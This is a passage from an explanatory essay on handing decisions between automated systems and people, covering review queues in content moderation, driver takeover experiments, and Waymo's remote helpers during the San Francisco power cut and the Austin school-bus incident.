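The expected loss is measured per hour, or per whatever period the model uses. The system sends the post to a person only if the benefit, multiplied by a chosen weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold rises as the queue grows. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long that type takes to review.

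This rule does not always favour the posts closest to the borderline. Take two invented types of post:

- Half of the posts of type A would do 1 unit of harm an hour if kept, and the other half would cost users 1 unit an hour if removed. The AI has no reason to prefer either choice, and loses 0.5 units on average.
- A fifth of the posts of type B would do 10 units of harm if kept, and the rest would cost users 5 units if removed. Keeping them loses 2 units on average and removing them loses 4, so the AI clearly should keep them.

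Reviewing a type B post avoids four times as much loss as reviewing a type A post, even though type A looks more uncertain. If each post would draw views for ten hours and the weight is 1, the system sends a type A post to reviewers only while fewer than 5 type A posts are waiting, and a type B post only while fewer than 20 type B posts are waiting.

Lykouris and Weng compared each policy with a benchmark with the same review capacity. If the AI makes every decision, or people do, the loss beyond that benchmark can grow in proportion to the longest time that posts stay in view. Under their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time. In their simulations, the rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the backlog.

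Such a rule would change reviewers' mix of cases from hour to hour. During a surge, the AI would keep the lower-stakes posts, so reviewers would make their most consequential decisions when they were busiest.

The model assumes that reviewers are always right, and this matters a great deal. Suppose reviewers misjudge the same share of harmful and harmless posts of type B. If that share is *e*, their average loss is:

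*e* × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 6*e*

With the AI alone, the loss on posts of type B is 2 units, so human review helps only if reviewers are wrong less than a third of the time. Participants in the wildlife experiment were wrong on about 40% of the photographs that the AI deferred. At that error rate, sending type B posts to people would raise the loss to 2.4 units, even with no queue.

Lykouris and Weng also considered an AI that is still learning. It learns only from the posts that people review, so their system sends reviewers some posts mainly because the answers will improve later decisions.

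### What moderators said about their tools

In 2025 Bloomberg interviewed 13 professional moderators for an article that ran in The Star as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*. All but one said the AI tools they had to use made their jobs harder.

Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation company in Kazakhstan, said that the AI's suggestions failed to match about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues did not look at them. A moderator of African TikTok videos, whom Bloomberg called Kevin, put the failure rate at up to 70%. In one video of a speeding car, the system had pointed to the fuel gauge instead of the speedometer. Kevin spends time correcting such errors and adding detailed labels. Michael Nkoko, who used to review posts for a Meta contractor, said that the software's wrong removals led to appeals, which made more work while his daily quota stayed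 the same.

These complaints are mostly about the extra work of correcting a poor assistant's mistakes and labeling material for training. They don't show that the posts had become harder to judge, or that moderators judged them less well. Kadenova's account suggests that automation bias is unlikely when a tool is so bad that people ignore it. Reviewers with a tool that is right most of the time may be more prone to it.

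Bloomberg's 13 interviews can reveal problems that platforms' statistics miss, but they can't show how common those problems are. Bloomberg did not choose the moderators at random, and people who expect software to replace them have reason to judge it harshly. Even with a random sample of 13, the 95% confidence interval for the share of moderators who felt this way would extend down to 64%. The moderators' estimates of 70% and 80% came from memory and described different tools at different companies.

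TikTok and Meta gave a different account. A TikTok representative told Bloomberg that AI could support moderators' well-being and help match posts to their cultural knowledge, and that people now concentrated on tasks that were "context-heavy but have lower prevalence". Meta (2026) reported that its newer AI had found twice as much content offering or soliciting adult sex as its review teams had, with over 60% fewer mistakes. That comparison comes from an early test on one kind of violation, so it gives little evidence of how well the AI judges bullying or hate. The moderators may also have been describing older tools than the ones Meta tested.

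### Distress and difficulty

The strongest case for automation is that it spares people from watching terrible things. Meta plans to give AI more of the "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and keep people for the most complex and consequential decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Once Meta has banned a video of a killing, matching software can already remove later copies without anyone watching them.

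The posts that distress reviewers most can be the easiest to judge. A video of a mutilation may take seconds to judge and disturb the reviewer for years. When a player of the war game *Call of Duty* says "I'm going to kill you", the reviewer is unlikely to be upset but may find it hard to tell whether the threat is real. If software handled posts like the video and people handled posts like the threat, reviewers would have a less distressing job, but each decision would be harder.

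TikTok told Bloomberg that its moderators removed 60% fewer videos that broke its rule on shocking and graphic content after software took on more of them. That figure covers the whole workforce, which was also shrinking. The number of TikTok's EU moderators fell by 41% between October 2024 and the first half of 2026. If both figures described the same people and period, which they probably do not, the average moderator would have removed about 32% fewer graphic videos. The 60% figure also leaves out graphic videos that moderators watched and left up.

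Facebook's figures suggest a smaller change in what each reviewer sees. Software made 73% of the removals for child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-injury, and graphic violence. Excluding spam, these categories made up 4.3% of all removals and 3.4% of those made by people. A reviewer who removes a fixed number of posts would therefore see somewhat less of this material than if people made every removal. However, bullying, hateful conduct and incitement made up 23% of all non-spam removals and 51% of those made by people. Reading abuse all day may also be distressing, though in a different way from watching violence. If spam is included, the share of graphic and exploitative material rises from 2.3% of all removals to 3.3% of those made by people, but Facebook is unlikely to have paid people to remove 11 million pieces of spam.

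Training the software also exposes people to disturbing material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that automation can protect moderators but points out that those who train the models face similar harm. Kevin described labelling a video of a fight by answering whether a hand came down at a certain speed, whether the victim reacted and whether there was blood. Labelling in such detail requires someone to look much more closely than an ordinary moderator, who could have stopped watching as soon as the violation was clear.

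Kevin said that he and his colleagues were suffering from "real depression" and that he did not plan to stay more than four years. His interview cannot show whether AI made this better or worse. To find out, a platform could track moderators' symptoms and the hours they spend on graphic material before and after it automates part of the work, and measure their accuracy separately.

### Fewer moderators in 2025 and 2026

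Platforms have sometimes narrowed their use of automation. In January 2025 Meta said that its automated scans had made too many mistakes, and decided to focus them on serious violations such as drugs and fraud. This may partly explain why people made most of its removals for bullying later that year. But by December 2025 Meta was planning to use large language models more widely and have people concentrate on the "most sensitive and difficult areas".

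The number of human moderators has fallen sharply. Bloomberg reported that X had halved its EU moderation staff since 2023, to 1,486, and that a Meta contractor had cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in April 2025. Social Media Today reported that the number of Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next count. TikTok's total fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although that was 64 more than in the previous half-year. In *TikTok continues to add users in EU*, Hutchinson (2026) found that the platform gained 9 million EU users over the same half-year.

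Dan Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that platforms were also moving some of the work to cheaper countries, so these cuts do not measure how much work AI has taken over. The cuts also do not show whether the remaining moderators have enough time for each post.

Some cuts also affect the people who handle the hardest cases. On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in its moderation and safety department. The workers' union said the staff at risk included people who write the rules, language and country experts, and specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. Front-line reviewers need these specialists most when the posts that reach them are ambiguous or dangerous.

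## Drivers asked to take over from automated driving

A driver who takes over from an automated car may have only seconds to understand a situation already in motion, whereas a content moderator can read a post twice before deciding. Of the five meanings of "harder", lost context therefore matters most here. A few driving experiments also presented the same event to people who had been using automation and to people who had not, a comparison that the evidence on moderation lacks.

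SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver stays responsible and must always watch the road. A Level 3 system takes full responsibility in certain conditions. The driver may then read or use a phone until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop safely, as Pipkorn (2022) explains in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*.

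A Level 2 driver therefore monitors the car, which people do badly when little goes wrong. A Level 3 driver takes over when the car hands off a situation it cannot handle, which is a kind of deferral. The experiments suggest that monitoring is the more dangerous job, even though the monitoring driver is already looking at the road.

### From the request to the first response

A driver who is reading when the request sounds has to notice it, look up, work out what is happening and decide what to do. Then they have to put their hands and feet on the controls, steer or brake, and steady the car. Drivers do not always follow that order. In Pipkorn's tests of takeovers on public roads, drivers began 72% of their responses by looking at the instrument display, where the message appeared, before putting their hands on the wheel.

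Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or the event that called for action, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. Averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows what changed takeover time when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

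| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available to take over | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

Holding a device slows a takeover much more than looking at one, probably because the driver has to put it down and move their arms. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, but they tend to check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slower takeover may mean the driver is being careful. The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

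Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, in which 26 drivers at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so the range does not show how long they would need in an emergency. The average of 2.72 seconds, however, understates how long drivers need, because it leaves out those who never responded.

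### Fast takeovers can be bad ones

A quick reaction to a takeover request can be a sign of trouble. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had drivers do a game-like task on a screen while a simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. The crash was five seconds away for 15 drivers and seven seconds away for 13.

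Drivers given five seconds to take over braked after an average of 2.1 seconds, and those given seven braked after 3.1. But the faster group drove worse. They checked their mirrors and blind spots less, and three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The middle lane was empty in this experiment, but on a real motorway, a driver who changed lanes without looking over their shoulder could have hit another car.

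The two extra seconds therefore gave drivers about one more second to decide and one more to manoeuvre. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) cites a review that estimated each additional second of warning adds only 0.27 seconds to takeover time, which would leave even more of the extra time for the manoeuvre.

Researchers sometimes conflate takeover time with takeover performance. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the meta-analysis of 129 studies with finding that longer warnings both lengthen takeover time and improve performance. The meta-analysis measured only time, and the claim about performance comes from an earlier review of 11 studies that it mentions in its introduction.

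In about 5% of cases in the public-road study, drivers switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead. A measure based only on takeover time would count these as successful takeovers, even though the drivers didn't know what was in front of the car. For up to 15 seconds after the request to take over, drivers in general looked at the road less than they did in ordinary driving.

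Steering may take longer still to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers through the first minute after a simulated car returned control to them. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then made a burst of them, and steadied after 35 to 40 seconds. Their gaze was more erratic when the automation had switched off because they were looking away.

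The simulator experiment gives weak support for the often-quoted claim that a driver needs 40 seconds to recover. It had no manual drivers for comparison, so some of the unsteadiness may be normal on that road. Its sample figures are also inconsistent, with 46 participants, missing data from 12 and results for 37. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a study on public roads in which every driver had steadied the car within five seconds. Drivers faced no hazard in that study or in the first minute of the simulator experiment, so the difference between 5 and 40 seconds probably comes more from the setting and the measures than from the difficulty of the takeover.

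### The same hazard with and without automation

A driver who takes over from automation and brakes hard in front of a crash may be reacting badly because they had not been driving, or sensibly because the event is frightening. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with people who were already driving, which few takeover experiments include.

Gold and colleagues had another 13 people drive the same route by hand. These drivers met the same crash, five or seven seconds ahead, with no warning sound, but reacted in about half the time taken by those who had been using automation. The researchers also compared the car's peak acceleration, which combines braking and swerving and shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip. With five seconds available, it averaged 6.8 m/s² after automation and 2.9 m/s² in manual driving. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8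 m/s².

The hazard was the same, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap. Distraction may explain a good part of it, because the manual drivers had no screen task, and someone looking at a tablet while driving by hand would also have done badly. The experiment measured the combined effect of automation and the distraction that Level 3 permits. That is the right comparison for judging the system, but it does not show that not controlling the car is harmful in itself.

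Some of the harm could also come from the drivers' posture. The manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road when the crash appeared, while the others had to get ready first. Pipkorn argues that starting the warning and the hazard together builds this delay into the result. One comparison suggests that the delay does not explain all of the harm. Drivers who had seven seconds after automation had more time left once they reacted than manual drivers who had five, yet their peak acceleration was still about twice as high. This is weak evidence that they lacked context as well as time, because only five manual drivers faced the five-second version.

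Readiness might not be enough, because automation may also disrupt how drivers steer once they take over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) notes that people who steer use their gaze to guide their hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over to avoid an obstacle strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision than manual drivers did.

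Two Swedish experiments tested what happens when drivers have time to prepare to take over. Both used a real car on a test track, with a hidden human driver in the back seat simulating the automation.

In the roadworks experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 people steer through a zone of cones by hand, and again after about 5 and 14 minutes of automated driving. The takeover request came five to seven seconds before the car ahead moved away and revealed the cones. After automation, drivers began to steer at about the same point as when driving by hand, or earlier, and nobody crashed. Their speeds and accelerations were slightly higher. But everyone had already driven through the cones twice by hand, so practice could have hidden some of the harm.

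The other experiment, reported in *It's about time!*, was more demanding. After 30 minutes, the car ahead pulled out to reveal a stationary balloon car three seconds away. Sixteen drivers had received a takeover request 18 seconds before they would reach it, and 17 had received one 9 seconds before. Another 15 had been using adaptive cruise control, which manages the speed but leaves the steering to the driver. All 48 avoided the obstacle. Drivers with the early request responded first, often braking before they could see the obstacle. Those using cruise control responded next, slightly before those with the late request.

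| Event | People compared | When the request came | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ahead, in a simulator | 28 after automation, 13 driving manually | As the hazard appeared | Peak acceleration two to three times as high |
| Roadworks, on a test track | 17, each driving both ways | 5 to 7 seconds before it appeared | Slightly higher speeds and accelerations |
| Stationary car, on a test track | 33 after automation, 15 with cruise control | 6 or 15 seconds before it appeared | Slightly later response with the late request, earlier with the early one |

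The pattern across the three experiments is consistent with takeovers being hard mainly when they begin too late, but does not prove this, because the first experiment used a simulator and the other two did not. People may feel less at risk in a simulator, and without realistic motion they may brake or swerve more violently than they would in a car. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car.

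To warn the driver early, the car must also detect the hazard early. The test-track researchers had placed the obstacle themselves, so they could trigger the request while another vehicle still hid it. A car on a motorway can predict the end of the stretch where its automation works, but it may not detect a crash behind a lorry until the driver could see it too. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. Until cars have these, the simulator result is the better guide to sudden hazards, and the test-track results apply to takeovers the car can plan.

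### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

An earlier study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), used the stationary-car event to test drivers supervising a highly reliable Level 2 system. The obstacle was either a balloon car or a garbage bag, and the system neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into it while looking at it.

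According to *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), the researchers had told these drivers to supervise throughout and had given objects in the lane as an example of something the system might not handle. Whenever a driver's attention strayed, the researchers reminded them to look ahead. The 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed at about the same rate as the other 46. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

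Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that supervising the car depends on drivers understanding that they have to act, and that looking at the road does not guarantee this understanding. Their failure to act resembles the omission errors of automation bias, except that the problem was in plain view.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed, but this finding is less informative because the researchers asked about trust after the event. Someone who has just hit a balloon car they expected the automation to avoid is likely to say they trusted it.

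The 2018 experiments alone could not show whether the event was simply too hard for drivers to handle. The later test with cruise control gives strong evidence that people who were still steering could handle it. All 15 drivers avoided the obstacle, and the chance of that would have been less than 1% if each had faced the same 28% risk of hitting it.

The Level 3 drivers also coped, although they had been free to read or use their phones. Pipkorn argues that the takeover request made it clear who was responsible, whereas some of the supervising drivers were waiting for the car to act. The comparison is between separate experiments with different volunteers, and no crashes among 33 people is compatible with a true crash rate of about one in ten. The comparison also favours Level 3 because its system issued a request when the driver needed to take over. A Level 2 system that fails to detect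 an obstacle would not issue a request. The results therefore support automation that can detect when it needs the driver, but they don't show that a driver who is reading would be safe if a Level 3 car missed a hazard.

### The Tempe crash and other failures of monitoring

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona. A backup driver was behind the wheel, but according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, she had been watching television on her phone.

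The safety driver in Tempe had to catch the errors of a system that needed no input from her most of the time, and she stopped watching, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The drivers who failed on the Swedish test track were watching but did not act. A camera that detects when someone looks away could have helped in Tempe, but in the final seconds before impact it would have detected no problem with most of the drivers who hit the balloon car or the bag.

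US crash investigators have found related problems in Level 2 cars sold to the public. Pipkorn cites National Transportation Safety Board reports from 2017, 2018 and 2019 in which drivers had gone for long periods without their hands on the wheel. According to the preface, drivers often misunderstood what their system could do or which mode it was in, and investigators named overreliance on the automation as a contributing factor and thought foreseeable misuse deserved more attention.

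Crash investigations cannot show how dangerous any of these habits is, because they leave out the drivers who did the same things and arrived safely. For example, hands-off driving preceded several real crashes, yet a rule that kept hands on the wheel made no difference on the test track. Whether holding the wheel helps may depend on what goes wrong. Pipkorn mentions a study by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which drivers responded better to a car drifting out of its lane when ignoring reminders had consequences, such as having to hold the wheel. Holding the wheel might help drivers correct a drift they can feel, but it does not help if they think the car is about to brake.

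People who own Level 2 cars have more varied experiences than the volunteers in these experiments. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla drivers. One said the car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear interstate in perfect weather, after which the driver did not use the system for about a month. Another said the car switched the automation off because it wrongly detected no hands on the wheel, so the safeguard caused a takeover even though the driver had been supervising properly.

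Such faults may keep owners more alert than half an hour of smooth driving on a test track would. They may also persuade the most sceptical drivers to stop using the system, leaving the more trusting ones to supervise it. Interviews can show that both reactions are possible but not how common they are.

What a supervising driver can do also affects who should answer for a crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that prolonged supervision weakens the ability to respond, and that a driver who has lost track of the scene needs time to recover it, which a sudden failure may not allow. On that view, blame should depend on whether the driver had a realistic chance to prevent the crash. The Swedish case is hard to square with this argument, because the cruise-control drivers showed that three seconds was enough for someone who expected to act. Their result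 doesn't establish whether it was enough for someone whom the automation had led to expect otherwise.

### Practice and routine takeovers

Drivers get faster with practice. They take over one second faster the second time than the first, which is among the largest effects in the meta-analysis. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had just practised. A car owner facing a first takeover request is therefore likely to take longer than the average of 2.72 seconds.

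It is less clear that practice makes people drive better once they have control. The meta-analysis did not measure how well people drove after taking over, and Gold and colleagues gave each person only one takeover so that learning would not affect the result. In the public-road study, each of the 30 drivers received four requests in an hour. Their responses were more closely related to what they were looking at when the request came than to how many requests they had already had.

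Merat and colleagues saw another kind of learning, in which drivers got better at avoiding takeovers. When looking away from the road switched the automation off, about half of the drivers had learned by the third time to keep it on by watching the road. The experiment cannot show whether they would also have been better at noticing a hazard.

Drivers in an experiment also practise at short intervals, whereas an owner whose car rarely needs help might go weeks between requests and lose much of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues recommend prioritising takeover training over new kinds of warning, which suggests regular practice of the sort airlines give pilots. No experiment described here followed drivers for months, so none shows whether people who leave most of their motorway driving to a car become worse at it.

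Many takeovers are easy for the driver. In one study on public roads, all 30 drivers resumed control within 10 seconds of every request, and none of the requests involved an emergency. The drivers were Volvo employees who knew that requests would come and had used the automation for only five or six minutes at a time, so their task was easier than a drowsy commuter's would be. Still, a driver who takes over at a motorway exit has only ordinary driving to do. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how hard the remaining work is, because a request may require anything from changing lanes in light traffic to avoiding a crash.

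## Remote helpers for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so when its software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a person in an office, perhaps thousands of miles away. These remote helpers answer only the questions they receive and do not watch the car in between. Their job is therefore almost entirely handling deferred decisions, with little of the monitoring that the backup driver in Tempe failed to do. This arrangement has still gone wrong in two ways at the robotaxi company Waymo. Too many simple questions arrived at once during a power cut in San Francisco, and a helper in Austin answered a question incorrectly.

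### How a car gets help

Helpers and cars communicate mainly through questions and answers, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). If a car meets unusually arranged cones at a building site, for example, it may send the helper a question about which lane they close. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors detect, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question. The helper can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.

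Waymo's helpers cannot steer or brake. They can propose a path, but the car's software checks it against what the sensors detect and can delay or refuse it if, say, a cyclist is about to cross. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a review of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked the companies what happens when a vehicle needs help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that Aurora's driverless trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told him that its cars keep driving themselves while they wait and usually resolve the question before a helper does. Helpers who do answer take "a matter of seconds" on average. If a car cannot find a safe way to continue, it may stop.

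Requests range from trivial ones, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, to serious ones. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a helper called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Waymo trains helpers on recordings of real events, tests them on each type of request and retrains them every six months, which gives them some protection against skill decay.

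In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one helper for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once. About half of the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. After each answer, a helper returns to a shared pool, and their next request may come from another city. Helpers were not in the car before the request, so they start each case with even less context than a driver who looks up from a phone.

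### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and in some cases to ask a helper to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

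The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator with city records from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
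| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the others, about 60. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion could have caused some of the stops. It has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, so we can't tell from these figures how much delay was due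 to slow answers.

City staff recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They believe the true number was higher, because employees had more urgent things to do than file reports. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The stalled cars also took up the fire department's time while it was receiving 58% more calls than usual.

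### Why average demand is a poor guide

A person can probably confirm easily that a traffic light is dark and the way is clear. None of the five meanings of "harder" quite covers what went wrong, because the job as a whole can become impossible even when each case is simple. A backlog is more disruptive here than in content moderation because the cars wait in the road.

Waymo plans its staffing from the mileage it expects and from records of help requests by city and time of day. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company's Chinmay Jain said that it analysed demand in detail and could add helpers accordingly (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). This planning works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because busy and quiet moments average out, but it fails when they all need help for the same reason.

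Suppose 800 cars each have a 2% chance of needing an answer in any given minute, for unrelated reasons, and each answer takes a helper one minute. The cars would send an average of 16 requests a minute, and 30 helpers would be enough more than 99.9% of the time.

Then the lights go out, and the chance that a moving car requests help in any given minute rises to 10%. In the first minute, 80 cars send a request and only 30 get an answer. The queue grows until about 500 cars are waiting. The 300 still moving then send about 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can answer, and each stopped car waits about 17 minutes. If this happened on one evening in a hundred, it would add less than one request a minute to average demand, so a manager who planned from the average would hardly notice it.

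Some robotaxis have also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Helpers may then need to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

Waymo could have stopped the service earlier. Its staff told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By the time requests surged, hundreds of cars were already on the streets.

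### Fewer questions in the next power cut

Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and they can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Waymo also told the city that it had created a system to handle the most urgent problems first and had improved its staffing for major incidents, though it gave no figure for the extra staff.

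These changes leave more decisions to the cars when the streets are most disorderly. Whether that is safe depends on how often the helpers' confirmations prevented mistakes, and Waymo has not published that figure. If the confirmations rarely prevented mistakes, the company was stopping cars in traffic for very little benefit.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its helpers are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. That limits the backlog whatever the cause. Waymo's blackout markings help only with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could produce thousands of questions about debris, closed roads and evacuation routes. Zoox's method still takes time to work, because cars already carrying passengers need somewhere safe to go.

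From July 2026, California law also requires companies to let police officers, firefighters and other emergency staff reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. The requirement does not cover requests that the cars send to remote helpers.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The car passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

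The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus. The car sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the helper answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, which still had its stop arms out. The vehicle behind followed, and there was no crash.

Anyone standing on the pavement could probably have answered the question correctly. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the helper got it wrong, but the helper plausibly lacked context, having joined after the car had stopped. The helper may have seen other vehicles passing the bus as if that were allowed. Rewinding the video might have helped, but it takes time, and Waymo judges helpers on speed as well as accuracy. The helper may also have misread the picture or the question.

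Markey's office asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo accepts foreign licences for its staff in the Philippines, but this helper was in Michigan. The typical delay between a car and Waymo's US centres is about 0.15 seconds, too short to keep the helper from seeing a bus that had already stopped with its signals on, although the connection could have been unusually bad at the time.

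The mistake also reveals a gap in Waymo's main safeguard, the car's ability to reject bad advice. Software can compare a proposed path with the positions of nearby cars and cyclists, but it has much less information for checking the answer to a question it could not settle itself. In this case the car had already correctly stopped, and the human's answer set it moving again. Adding a person made the result worse, as in the worked example of a reviewer who rechecks an accurate AI.

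Helpers' mistakes do not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by the time Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall, a month before the helper's error, updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March 2026. The NTSB had not determined the cause of the January incident when it published its preliminary findings in March.

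### Fewer crashes, but an unknown amount of help

These failures occurred in a service with a good crash record. Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the difference is so large that occasional mistakes by helpers are unlikely to reverse it.

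Crash figures leave out other kinds of harm, such as a delayed ambulance or a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A system can be safer than people overall but worse at one task. The safety researcher Philip Koopman made a rough estimate that Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The estimate depends on how many violations by human drivers go unrecorded.

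The record also reflects the combined performance of the cars and their helpers, so it cannot show how safe the cars would be without helpers. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often helpers intervene. Waymo said that requests for help per mile had fallen as its software improved, but gave no rate.

The small number of helpers is consistent with cars needing help either rarely or often. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or some 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 helpers who were never idle could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate is probably much lower, because some helpers handle longer incidents and a company needs spare capacity to answer within seconds.

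### Cars that do not ask

Because nobody watches the cars continuously, a helper can do little about a mistake that the car's software does not recognize. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

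Neither account mentions a remote helper. If the cars sent no request, more helpers would not have prevented the incidents. The cars would instead need software that recognizes a closed road or requests help when a road might be closed. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect roadworks and emergency vehicles before it lets them return.

At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, about 50% more than it had in February. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The hand-signal problem could matter most in another power cut, when police direct traffic at junctions where the traffic lights are out and remote helpers are likely to be busiest.

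## Rating AI answers when the AI judge is unsure

AI developers can use people to judge a model's answers in much the same way that Waymo uses helpers to answer questions from its cars in traffic. Raters have more time, though, and can spend several minutes on a hard case.

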